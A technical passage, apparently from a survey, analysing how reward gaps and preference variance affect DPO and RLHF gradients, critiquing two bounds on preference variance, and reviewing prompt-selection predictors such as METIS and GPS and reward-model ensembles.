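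### In DPO, the gap only decides the label

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\; \underbrace{\sigma\big(h(y_l) - h(y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\; \underbrace{\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]}_{\text{direction}}$$

The split into a weight and a direction comes from *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026). The weight depends on the implicit reward gap, $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, which is zero for every pair at the first step, so every pair starts with a weight of one half. As the policy learns to separate the two responses, the weight falls, reaching 0.12 when the implicit gap is 2. Neither the weight nor the loss depends on the reward model's scores, so two pairs with the same implicit gap have the same weight even if their reward gaps are very different.

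DPO can recover the size of the reward gap if the noise in the labels follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose many raters compare the same two responses and a fraction $q$ of them prefer the first. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\text{implicit gap}) = q$. Under Bradley-Terry, $q = \sigma(\text{true gap})$, so the implicit gap should end up equal to the true reward gap, and training stops changing it at that point. But a reward model always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, so $q$ is effectively 1. The loss then keeps falling as the policy moves the two responses further apart, even if their scores were nearly tied.

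A larger gap can still help because the label is more likely to be right. If one rater labels a pair of responses with a true gap of $g$, the label is wrong with probability $\sigma(-g)$. Wrong labels cancel an equal number of right ones, so the average push at the first step is the full push multiplied by $1 - 2\sigma(-g)$. The table applies this to a pair with one refusal and one compliant response. The last column gives the plain RLHF gradient for the same policy when it is evenly split between refusing and complying.

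| Reward gap | Chance that a rater disagrees | DPO push, reward model's label | Average DPO push, one rater's label | RLHF gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.50β | 0.02β | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.50β | 0.12β | 0.125 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.50β | 0.23β | 0.25 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.50β | 0.45β | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.50β | 0.50β | 1.5 |

With human labels, the average push is nearly four times as strong at a gap of 3 as at a gap of 0.5. Increasing the gap from 3 to 6 strengthens the push by only about 10%, whereas the RLHF gradient doubles. With the reward model's own labels, the push is equally strong in every row, but nearly half of raters would object to its direction in the first row.

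These disagreement rates apply to the true gap. If half of an observed gap of 3 is the reward model's error, as in the example where quality and error have equal variances, the true gap is around 1.5 and about 18% of raters would disagree.

A reward gap could also matter through the direction term. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so if two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel in the subtraction. Two refusals that differ only in their last sentence therefore produce a gradient from that sentence alone. Responses with very different scores probably differ more in their text on average, and so would produce larger gradients. This link is loose, though, because one wrong digit can make a correct solution worthless, and two equally good stories can have hardly a sentence in common. The two stories would produce a large DPO gradient,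 but its direction would depend on which story was labeled as preferred, and that would be decided nearly at random.

Li and colleagues are among the few to have measured DPO gradients against the score gap. They trained on UltraFeedback for one epoch, sorted the pairs into thirds by the difference in a judge's scores, and found that the variance of the gradient's length was 1.7 to 2 times as large in the group labeled high as in the group labeled low. It is unclear which group is which, because the paper defines the measure so that high means a clear preference but later gives the clearest pairs low ranks. The paper's theory doesn't resolve this. It predicts noisier gradients for unclear pairs because an implicit gap near zero supposedly makes the weight swing between 0 and 1, but near zero the weight stays close to one half. We therefore can't tell from this measurement whether a larger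 score gap means a larger DPO gradient.

### The two theorems on preference variance

Guo and colleagues aim to give DPO the kind of bound that RLHF has. Their first theorem states that, for a given prompt,

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\| \le 8\beta L \gamma \cdot \mathrm{PVar}_\theta^{1/3}$$

$\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ is the variance of $\sigma(h(y) - h(y'))$ over pairs of the policy's responses. The subscript $\theta$ indicates that it uses the policy's implicit rewards instead of a reward model's scores, so we can call it *implicit PVar*.

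The proof follows the one for RLHF and goes like this.

1. Write the gradient as an average over pairs $(y_w, y_l)$. Each pair contributes $(1 - P)$ times the direction term, where $P$ is the policy's implicit probability that $y_w$ is the better response.
2. Pick a threshold $c$. Call a pair *extreme* if $P$ is more than $c$ away from one half, and split the gradient in two by replacing $P$ with one half for the extreme pairs and treating the correction separately.
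3. After the replacement, every pair has $P$ within $c$ of one half. The part with $P$ exactly one half averages out to zero, and the rest is at most $4\beta L\gamma c$.
4. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, the share of extreme pairs is at most $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta / c^2$. Each contributes at most $4\beta L\gamma$ to the correction.
5. Add the two limits and choose the $c$ that makes the total smallest, which is $(2\,\mathrm{PVar}_\theta)^{1/3}$. The total comes to about 7.56 times $\beta L\gamma\,\mathrm{PVar}_\theta^{1/3}$, and the theorem rounds 7.56 up to 8.

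DPO usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model. At that point $h$ is zero for every response, every implicit preference is exactly one half, and implicit PVar is zero for every prompt. If the theorem applied to ordinary DPO, every gradient would then be zero and training could never start.

In the example with a refusal probability of one half, two responses drawn at random are the same half of the time and contribute no gradient. Otherwise, one refuses and the other complies. A labeler marks the refusal as chosen, and the pair contributes a gradient of size $\beta/2$. The average size is therefore $\beta/4$, which exceeds the theorem's upper bound of zero.

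The discrepancy comes from step 3. The full proof, in the paper's Appendix B, draws both $y_w$ and $y_l$ independently from the policy. No rater or reward model compares them, and the "chosen" response is the one drawn first. Under that assumption, the refusal is the chosen response in half of the mixed pairs and the rejected response in the other half, so the gradients cancel and the theorem is correct. But it describes DPO with labels that carry no information, whereas the paper's main experiments pair the highest-scoring of five responses with the lowest-scoring.

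One can repair the result by putting the labeler back in. Let $q$ be the probability that the labeler prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $P$ the policy's implicit probability as before. Averaging the loss over labels gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\Big[(q - P)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

At the first step, $P$ is one half, and the average of $(q - \tfrac12)^2$ is the labeler's PVar. The gradient is then at most $4\beta L\gamma$ times the square root of that PVar. So the idea behind PVar is sound for the first step if the labels come from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model estimates their preferences well. It fails when the reward model assigns labels by rank, because $q$ is then 0 or 1 for every untied pair, and $(q - \tfrac12)^2$ is 0.25 however small the reward gap.

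Later in training, the formula depends on how much the labeler's preferences differ from the policy's own. A prompt with very high PVar under the reward model can still produce almost no gradient if the policy has already learned those preferences. PVar measured only once, before training, won't reflect this.

The second theorem of Guo and colleagues is meant to justify just such a measurement. It replaces implicit PVar with the PVar that a developer can compute in advance, from a reward model's scores and the initial policy's responses, plus an error term:

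$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\| \le 8\beta L \gamma \cdot \big(\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}} + \Xi\big)^{1/3}$$

The error $\Xi$ has three parts:

- *Mismatch* is twice the largest difference, over all possible responses, between the policy's implicit reward and the reward model's score.
- *Reward model error* is a multiple of the largest difference between the reward model's score and the true reward.
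- *Drift* is six times the total variation distance between pairs of responses from the current policy and pairs from the initial one. That distance runs from 0, when the two distributions are the same, to 1, when they don't overlap.

The proof compares the two PVars in stages, through the PVar of the true reward. The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so if two reward functions differ by at most $\Delta$ on any response, each preference probability changes by at most $\Delta/2$ and PVar by at most $2\Delta$. Changing the policy that writes the responses changes PVar by at most six times the total variation distance. Adding these bounds and substituting the sum into the first theorem gives the second. The proof doesn't need the true reward, though. Comparing the policy's implicit reward directly with the reward model's score removes the term for reward model error. The theorem is therefore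 no reason to think that an accurate reward model improves the selection.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the error terms not dominating, and they take their training results as a sign that this condition holds. Under the theorem, however, the error terms dominate from the start. PVar can never exceed 0.25. Before training, the implicit reward is zero for every response, so if a prompt has a reward gap of 4, at least one response's score differs from zero by 2 or more, whatever constant is added to all the scores. The mismatch is therefore at least 4, which is sixteen times the largest possible PVar. The mismatch also grows with the gap, so the bound is weakest for the prompts that the method selects.

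The paper argues that DPO's implicit penalty keeps drift small, because Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance in terms of the KL divergence that the penalty measures. But for this inequality to keep the drift term below 0.25, the divergence from the initial policy would have to stay under about 0.002 nats per response, and useful preference training usually moves a policy much further than that. The second theorem also uses unlabeled pairs, as the first does. So neither theorem explains why high-PVar prompts should help DPO, and the case for them has to rest on the training results.

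### A ceiling on the gradient is not a floor

These are all upper bounds. They show that a prompt with little spread can't change the policy much under the stated conditions, but they don't imply that a prompt with a lot of spread will. Guo and colleagues make that unsupported inference when they argue that high-PVar prompts give more impactful updates because their upper bound is higher.

The gradient can be tiny even when the reward variance is as high as possible. Suppose a prompt has a million equally likely responses, half with a reward of +1 and half with −1, and the policy has a separate adjustable number for each response. Razin and colleagues use such policies, which they call tabular, in some of their proofs. The reward variance is 1, the maximum for rewards between −1 and +1, but the gradient has a length of only 0.001 because each response is so rare that changing its probability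 barely affects the expected reward. A single sampled response gives a gradient estimate with a length of about 1, so an update from a few samples is nearly all noise. A real network shares its parameters among all responses, so it does better when the good ones have something in common, such as a polite tone. If they share nothing the network can pick up, the large gap is of little use.

*MMR1* (2025), on training models that reason about images and text, claims that a small enough step on a prompt improves the expected reward by at least a constant times the reward variance. But the proof assumes that the squared gradient is at least a constant $c_{\min}$ times the variance, which is most of what needs to be proved. In the example with a million responses, $c_{\min}$ could be no larger than one in a million. The paper derives the assumption from a standard regularity condition, that the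 Fisher information matrix is positive definite (roughly, every change to the parameters changes the distribution of responses). That condition isn't enough, because a language model has vastly more possible responses than parameters, so rewards can vary a great deal across responses even when no small change to the parameters would raise the expected reward.

*Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) proves lower bounds on improvement for GRPO that subtract a penalty for how far the policy moves. The weights on that penalty depend on the policy and the data, whereas similar bounds for proximal policy optimization use fixed constants. The GRPO bounds don't give a general rule that prompts with more reward spread bring more improvement.

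Even a gradient that really is large may point the wrong way. What a developer cares about is some target $T$, such as how well the policy does on new prompts according to people. A small step of size $\eta$ along the update $u$ from one prompt changes the target by approximately

$$\eta\, \nabla T \cdot u = \eta\, \|\nabla T\|\, \|u\| \cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the update and the direction that would improve the target fastest. If $u$ is close to zero, the target hardly moves, whatever the angle. If $u$ is large, the target may rise, fall or stay where it is. Reward variance and PVar bear only on $\|u\|$.

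Whether the update points in the right direction depends on whether the large differences in score are correct. If a story scores far above the rest because it contains the word "galactic", the update pushes the model strongly towards that word. Razin and colleagues similarly find that a reward model's accuracy determines how well its objective lines up with the true reward, while the variance of its scores determines how steep that objective is. They prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slow to raise the true reward if it gives almost the same score to all the likely responses, while one that gets nearly every pair wrong can raise it quickly if it scores one good response far above everything else. So for training, getting the largest gaps right may matter more than getting most of the rankings right.

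DPO can also fail because its loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. The loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses even more probability. The policy may shift that lost probability to responses that no one has scored.

A policy can still have something to learn from a prompt with low reward spread. If it fails in the same way every time, there is no gap, just as when it always succeeds. Razin and colleagues stressed in 2023 that the RLHF gradient vanishes in both cases, while the gradient of supervised training on a good example generally does not. A developer who drops every low-gap prompt would drop these failures too. It seems better to check each prompt's mean reward first, allowing for its unreliability across prompts, and to write example responses for the prompts that score badly.

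## Predicting the gap from the prompt text alone

The gap predictor that needs the least compute uses only the text of the prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 1.6 trillion arithmetic operations to process a 100-token prompt and about 40 trillion to write five 500-token responses to it. If the text is enough to predict how far apart the responses' scores will be, a developer can rank a large pool of prompts with a small fraction of the compute needed for sampling.

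The procedure is ordinary supervised learning:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts from the pool.
2. Generate several responses to each with the policy, at the temperature that the training run will use, and score them.
3. Compute the target for each prompt, such as the gap or the reward variance.
4. Turn each prompt into a list of numbers, its *features*, and fit a regression from the features to the target.
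5. Test the regression on sampled prompts that were not used to fit it, then apply it to the rest of the pool.

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) predicted mean reward, rather than the reward gap, from the prompt text in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. They took 4,000 prompts, a thousand each from coding, math, instruction following and general chat, and sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five open models. A small separate model turned each prompt into an *embedding*, a vector of 1,024 numbers that encodes its content. They then fitted a ridge regression, a weighted sum of those numbers with a penalty on large weights, to half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The training half took 64,000 responses per open model, compared with about 300,000 to sample five responses for every prompt in UltraFeedback.

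### Features, targets and splits

An embedding of the prompt doesn't depend on the policy. The policy's own *hidden state*, its vector of internal activations at the end of the prompt, may carry more relevant information, such as whether a refusal is likely to follow. Computing it takes one pass over the prompt and no generation. However, hidden states usually have several thousand dimensions, so a regression on a few hundred prompts can easily fit noise. Simpler features, such as the prompt's length, are also available before generation. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) uses prompt-side entropy, which measures how uncertain the current policy is when predicting the tokens of the prompt itself.

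Variances are usually skewed, so a few prompts with very large variances would dominate a squared-error fit. Predicting the logarithm of the variance reduces this problem. If the scores are normally distributed, it also makes the sampling noise equally large for every prompt, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 when there are five responses. Variances of zero need a small constant added before taking the logarithm. A developer who only wants to keep the top 30% of prompts could instead predict whether a prompt belongs to that group.

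Noise in the target also limits how well any predictor can score. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the true variances have a standard deviation across prompts equal to half their mean. A perfect predictor of the true variance would explain only 29% of the variation in estimates from five responses, compared with 76% for estimates from 32. With five responses, the limit for the gap is about the same. Test prompts therefore need many responses each, while training prompts need fewer because their errors partly cancel in the fit. Under the same assumptions, and if the features explain little of the variation, about four responses per training prompt is the best use of a fixed total.

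The split between training and test data has to keep all responses to a prompt, and to any near-copies of it, on the same side. Otherwise, a regression could score well by memorizing prompts that appear in both. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found only 509 distinct opening messages, ignoring capitalization and spacing, among the 519 validation prompts of HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated responses. They kept the copies together.

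### How much the text reveals about mean reward

The usual measure of accuracy is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the average every time, and negative for predictions worse than that. The table gives the held-out $R^2$ values that Hasanaliyev and colleagues found for mean reward. Each range covers the five policies.

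| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Math | Instruction following | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

A simple regression can predict a fair part of the mean reward, but some of its success comes from distinguishing coding questions from chat messages. Within math, it has almost nothing to predict for two of the three reward models. A developer whose prompts all belong to one category should expect accuracy closer to the single-category figures.

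Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got lower values on HelpSteer2. Ridge regression on a sentence embedding explained 0.07 to 0.31 of the variance in per-prompt mean reward on held-out prompts, depending on the reward model, and 0.38 to 0.53 on the prompts used to fit it. Hidden states from an 8-billion-parameter base model raised the in-sample figure to between 0.69 and 0.79 for the three reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, but the held-out figure was only 0.11 to 0.40, so the in-sample results greatly overstate how well hidden states predict reward on new prompts.

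Noise in the target probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Each HelpSteer2 mean is an average of only two responses. Given how much of each reward model's variation lies between prompts, even a perfect predictor of the true means would have reached only about 0.51 to 0.78. The HelpSteer2 regressions also had far fewer training prompts.

These figures are all for mean reward, and neither study tested whether the prompt text predicts the gap or the variance. A regression could predict the mean well just by learning how much the reward model raises or lowers all scores for a given prompt, an offset that cancels in the gap. There are signs of this on HelpSteer2, where prompt length and the number of turns alone explained 0.01 to 0.24 of the variance in mean reward. Among single-turn prompts, all 17 released reward models tested gave lower average scores to responses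 to the longer half of the prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, whereas human ratings were about the same for both halves. At least part of what the text predicts is therefore a bias in the reward model.

The other study, by Hasanaliyev and colleagues, gives some reason to think that the text contains more information than this. They used their predictions to choose which of the five policies should answer each prompt. A shift shared by all responses to a prompt cancels when policies are compared, so it can't explain why their router did better than sending every prompt to one fixed policy at a similar cost. Prompt text therefore helps predict which policy will do better. It may also help predict how much one policy's responses will differ from each other, but that is a separate question.

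### With 0-or-1 rewards, difficulty is enough

Most published work on predicting spread uses verifiable rewards, where the problem is easier. When the reward is 0 or 1, its variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate, so a predictor of difficulty also predicts variance. Kim and colleagues focused on such rewards for this reason, although their method could use any numerical reward.

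The success rate also helps predict how the variance will change as the policy improves, which the variance alone cannot do. Prompts with success rates of 10% and 90% have the same variance now, but the variance of the hard one will rise and that of the easy one will fall. Kim and colleagues therefore keep hard prompts with occasional successes and are less interested in those that the policy has nearly mastered.

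There is a catch in converting a predicted success rate into a variance. Consider a math problem that the policy either always solves or never solves, with no way to tell which from the text. The best estimate of $p$ is 0.5, which implies the highest possible variance, although the true variance is zero. More generally, if $\bar p$ is the predicted success rate and $p$ is uncertain,

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

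Selecting prompts with a predicted success rate near 0.5 will favour prompts for which the predictor is uninformative. Predicting the reward variance directly avoids this.

With continuous rewards, the mean does not determine the variance. Suppose two programming problems are each graded by the share of tests that a program passes. On the first, every program passes half the tests, while on the second, half of the programs pass every test and the rest pass none. Both have a mean reward of 0.5, but the variances are 0 and 0.25. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a mean near 0 or 1 guarantees a small variance. Scores from a reward model have no fixed top or bottom, so no mean guarantees this for them.

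### Using the policy to predict its own variance

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, use the policy as the predictor. Their method, METIS, gives the policy a few prompts with known reward variances and has it estimate the variance of a new one. In the math experiments, one training step goes like this:

1. Draw 2,048 candidate prompts, eight times as many as the step will train on.
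2. Pick three examples from the prompts used in the previous step, whose variances are now known. They are the ones with variances closest to 0, 0.10 and 0.25.
3. For each candidate, give the policy an explanation of reward variance, the three examples in that order, and the candidate prompt. The policy writes a short comment and picks one of eleven values from 0 to 0.25.
4. Keep the 256 candidates with the highest estimates, generate eight responses to each, and compute the actual variances.
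5. Train the policy on those responses as usual and, with a weight of 0.01, on its own estimates.

The examples are chosen only by their variances, not by their similarity to the candidate, and every candidate in a step gets the same three. They can show the policy what scale to use and roughly how capable it currently is.

An estimate $\hat v$ earns a reward of $1 - 16(\hat v - v)^2$, where $v$ is the variance of the eight rewards. Estimating 0.12 when the actual variance is 0.109 earns 0.998, and estimating 0.25 when the actual variance is zero earns 0. Training makes estimates more likely if they earn more than the recent average. It needs no responses beyond those the policy already has to generate.

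All the rewards in these experiments were verifiable. Math answers earned 0 or 1, programs earned the share of tests they passed, and function-calling responses earned a score between 0 and 1 based on a reference sequence of calls. The updates subtracted the group's mean reward but didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the reward differences still affected training.

On math, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached its best checkpoint 2.1 times as fast as with random prompts. The 4-billion-parameter version was 1.1 times as fast, and its accuracy averaged over four benchmarks was 28.8%, compared with 27.6%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on code reached 41.3% instead of 39.5%. On function calling, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 49.8%, but reaching the best checkpoint took 4.9 hours instead of 4.2. The estimates added about 3.9% to the time per step. For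 math and code, Zheng and colleagues ran each experiment three times and chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on the same benchmarks they report. This probably makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

They also tested a more conventional predictor, Prompt Curriculum Learning, which is a separate copy of the pretrained model with a small output head that predicts a number from the last hidden state. It keeps learning during the run. For code, it predicted the variance directly. It reached 28.2% with the smaller Qwen model on math and 40.6% with Llama on code, achieving at least half of METIS's improvement in both cases. With a third model on code, it did no better than random prompts. Ordinary regression on hidden states is therefore a reasonable first approach.

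The *ablations*, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, used the 4-billion-parameter model and math problems:

| How prompts were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 27.6% |
| Policy's estimates, trained on actual variances | 28.8% |
| Policy's estimates, not trained | 28.4% |
| Estimates from a separate copy, trained | 27.3% |
| Estimates from a separate copy, not trained | 26.9% |

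The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 1.0 points, so training the estimates may have contributed little or nothing. Using the current policy instead of a separate copy seems to matter more. Without the three examples, 88% of the answers contained no usable estimate, mostly because the policy tried to solve the problem instead, and accuracy fell to about that of random selection. A 1.7-billion-parameter model did the same in 93.5% of cases even with the examples, and METIS gave it no advantage.

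It is harder to tell how accurate the estimates are. The reward for estimates rose during training, but that is weak evidence, because answering 0.125 to everything would earn at least 0.75 on every prompt. The estimates stayed spread out, which rules out this shortcut. The prompts that METIS selected are better evidence. On a hard set of problems, their average success rate rose towards 50% faster than with the other methods, and on an easy set it rose above 50% and then came back down. So the estimates separate problems of medium difficulty from the others to some extent.

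Other results suggest that the separation is rough. Choosing from four, eight or twelve times as many candidates as needed made almost no difference, though an accurate predictor should benefit from having more to choose from. The coarse scale might also explain this, if many candidates tie for the highest value. In two sample answers that Zheng and colleagues print, the policy uses the rule that more complex problems have higher variance. Both estimates were close, but the rule fails for problems so hard that the policy never solves them, because these have no variance.

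METIS also learns only from the prompts it selects. If the policy gives a good prompt a low estimate, nothing in that step corrects the mistake. A developer could reduce this problem by also training on a few random prompts at every step, and those prompts would provide an unbiased test of the estimates.

### A small predictor that follows the policy

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, use a separate predictor with only 20 million parameters in their method, Generalizable Predictive Prompt Selection (GPS). On a set of 40,000 competition math problems, they first tried estimating a prompt's success rate from those of prompts with similar embeddings. For a fixed policy, the estimates had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual success rates, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation, so similar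 wording is a poor indicator of whether two math problems are equally hard. This agrees with the low values for math in the table of mean rewards.

GPS therefore adds information about the policy's current performance. A small transformer compresses the prompts from the latest training batch and their success rates into a short vector, the *difficulty context*. A second small network combines this context with a prompt's embedding and outputs a predicted success rate. As the policy improves, the context changes, and so do the predictions for every prompt in the pool, including those the policy has never attempted. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) instead tracks each prompt separately. When Qu and colleagues compared the two methods under random sampling, GPS's predictions correlated better with actual success rates.

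GPS trains its predictor after every batch. A version of the context that includes the new results has to reproduce the success rates just observed, and a penalty keeps it close to the context that GPS would have inferred from the previous batch. The penalty makes the context useful for forecasting, because the new results don't exist yet when GPS selects prompts. GPS averages its predictions over several random draws of the context to allow for uncertainty about the policy's state.

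When choosing a batch, GPS favours prompts with a predicted success rate near 50% and gives a bonus to prompts whose embeddings differ from each other and from those in the last batch. Both main tasks used verifiable rewards. Math answers scored 0 or 1. Number puzzles, in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target, also gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. The table compares average accuracy and total training time for GPS, random selection and DAPO's filter.

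| Policy and task | Random prompts | DAPO's filter | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, math | 54.9%, 16 h | 56.5%, 30 h | 56.5%, 16 h |
| 7 billion, math | 65.5%, 40 h | 67.0%, 77 h | 67.4%, 49 h |
| 4 billion, puzzles | 62.5%, 2.9 h | 66.2%, 4.9 h | 66.6%, 3.4 h |
| 8 billion, puzzles | 62.9%, 4.3 h | 68.5%, 6.9 h | 68.6%, 5.0 h |

GPS needed only 31% to 34% as many responses as DAPO's filter for comparable accuracy. DAPO's filter generated at least three times as many responses per step as the update used, so most of the saving comes from not generating the extra responses, and random selection would save about as much. GPS generates exactly as many responses per step as random selection, but its predictor improved results by 1.6 to 1.9 points on math and 4.1 to 5.7 points on the puzzles. Random selection needed 1.4 to 2 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. The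 predictor takes between one and two seconds per step, but total training time rose in three of the four cases because the selected prompts led to longer responses.

Predicting difficulty accounts for only part of this improvement. When Qu and colleagues removed the bonus for varied prompts, performance dropped substantially. Replacing the changing context with a fixed mapping from prompts to success rates also made the results worse. A developer who copies only the regression should therefore expect a smaller benefit.

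### What carries over to preference training

Neither METIS nor GPS was tested on the scores of a reward model trained on human preferences. In the closest experiment, which was preliminary, Qu and colleagues trained on the number puzzles with continuous rewards for the steps of a solution. They changed the predictor's target from the success rate to the reward variance and again did better than with random prompts. They describe the variance predictions as reliable. This shows that the approach can work with rewards other than 0 or 1, but the puzzles are all of one type and have answers that a program can check.

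Whether a policy can solve an equation depends only on the policy and the equation, but in preference training the spread also depends on the reward model. Two apologies from the same policy may get different scores because of what the reward model rewards, and the policy has no direct information about this. In-context examples might provide some, though three seems very few. A regression on features of the prompt can learn what the reward model rewards from the data, but the developer will have to refit it whenever the reward model changes.

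METIS's numerical scale also depends on rewards lying between 0 and 1, which means their variance can't exceed 0.25. Reward-model scores have no such limit, so METIS's eleven possible values wouldn't make sense for their variance. Preference variance (PVar) does range from 0 to 0.25, so a developer could keep METIS's format and predict PVar instead. PVar's drawbacks would remain, including its dependence on well-calibrated scores.

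Prediction could be easier on preference data that mixes safety requests, chat and creative writing than on a set of competition problems, because reward spread probably varies more between types of prompt and embeddings are good at recognising types. A predictor should therefore have to beat a simple baseline, such as each category's average spread combined with prompt length. If it can't, the developer could skip the regression and sample more prompts from the categories with the widest spread. How much an imperfect predictor is worth beyond that baseline depends on the compute needed to generate the responses it saves.

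The training sample should cover every type of prompt in the pool. The predictions of Qu and colleagues' trained predictor still correlated with success rates on most benchmarks it had not been trained on, but the correlation weakened as the tasks became less like the training problems. For preference training, a regression fitted to mean rewards or success rates predicts the wrong quantity. It is safest to fit the gap or variance directly, using responses from the current policy and scores from the reward model that will be used in training.

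## Using reward-model ensembles to tell a wide gap from an uncertain one

A predictor fitted to one reward model's gaps will reproduce that model's mistakes, such as high scores for stories that contain the word "galactic". Developers can catch some of these mistakes by scoring the same responses with several reward models, called an *ensemble*. If all the models score the same response much higher, the gap is more likely to be real than if half of them score the other response higher.

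### Two kinds of spread

Suppose several reward models score the same responses to one prompt, and let $r_k(y)$ be model $k$'s score for response $y$. The scores vary across responses under one model, which is the reward variance, and across models for the same response, which is disagreement. A developer who puts all the scores into one list and computes a single variance gets a mixture of the two. By the law of total variance,

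$$\mathrm{Var}_{k,y}[r_k(y)] = \mathrm{Var}_y\big(\mathbb{E}_k[r_k(y)]\big) + \mathbb{E}_y\big(\mathrm{Var}_k[r_k(y)]\big)$$

The first term is the spread of the ensemble's average scores across responses. The second is the models' average disagreement about a single response.

Not all of that disagreement matters. One model may score every response to a prompt two points higher than another model does, which leaves the gaps unchanged. For two responses A and B, let $g_k$ be model $k$'s score for A minus its score for B, $\bar g$ the average of these gaps, and $m_k$ the average of the model's two scores. Then

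$$\mathrm{Var}_{k,y}[r_k(y)] = \frac{\bar g^2}{4} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_k(g_k)}{4} + \mathrm{Var}_k(m_k)$$

The three terms measure the gap the models agree on, their disagreement about the gap, and harmless differences in their overall level. Averaging each model's reward variance removes the third term but still mixes the first two.

### Four reward models and two pairs

Suppose four reward models compare A with B on two different prompts. A negative gap means that the model prefers B.

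| | Agreed pair | Disputed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps under the four models | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0 | 5, −1, 4, 0 |
| Mean gap | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 2.55 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.86 | −0.55 |
| Average reward variance | 1.005 | 2.625 |
| Average chance that a rater prefers A | 88% | 69% |

For the disputed pair, the gaps differ from their mean by 3, −3, 2 and −2. The squared differences average 6.5, so the standard deviation is 2.55. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four would give lower bounds of 1.84 and −0.94. The last row averages the Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from each gap.

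A developer who ranks prompts by average reward variance would choose the disputed pair first. The mean gap contributes 1 to the variance for both pairs, while disagreement between the models adds 1.625 for the disputed pair and 0.005 for the other. Ranking by the mean gap minus one standard deviation, an *ensemble lower bound*, reverses the order. This bound is a rule of thumb, since four models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and a more cautious developer could subtract two standard deviations instead.

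The developer has to choose the two responses and their order before computing the gaps, and use the same ones for every model. If each model's gap is measured between its own highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, no gap can be negative. The disputed gaps then become 5, 1, 4 and 0, which hides the disagreement over which response is better. With more than two responses, the developer can choose the ones with the highest and lowest average scores across the models, then compute every model's gap between those two.

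### Putting the scores on a common scale

Reward models often score on different scales. In the example where the models agree, if the third model used a scale ten times as wide, its gap would be 18 instead of 1.8. The mean gap would rise to 6.05 and the lower bound would fall to −0.85, even though the models agree as closely as before.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract a constant from each model's scores and divide by another, choosing both constants on separate calibration data. They warn that converting scores to ranks isn't enough to justify averaging. If equal steps in a model's score don't mean equal steps in quality, the developer has to fit the conversion of each model's scores to a common target, such as human preferences on labelled pairs.

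This still leaves the per-prompt offset, which pairwise training doesn't determine. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that high variance across raw scores may reflect real uncertainty, or only that the reward models converged to different but equivalent solutions. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models identically on the same data and got widely varying scores for one correct answer about who created Superman. They treat such variance as uncertainty, but scores for a single response can't show how much of it comes from differences in offset.

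The offsets cancel if one computes the standard deviation of the gaps, but not if one first computes bounds for each response, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* does (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). Its lower bound for a comparison is the low estimate for one response minus the high estimate for the other. Suppose the four models in the example where the models agree had average scores of −3, −1, 1 and 3 for the prompt. With bounds one standard deviation from each response's mean score, the lower bound on the gap would be about −2.5, even though every model's gap is near 2.

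### Using an ensemble before the policy writes anything

A reward model needs a response to score, so an ensemble can't evaluate a prompt alone. The developer can give the ensemble responses from another source or train predictors on its past scores.

| What the developer uses | Cost for each new prompt | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses from a dataset | Scoring | Reflects differences between the models that wrote them |
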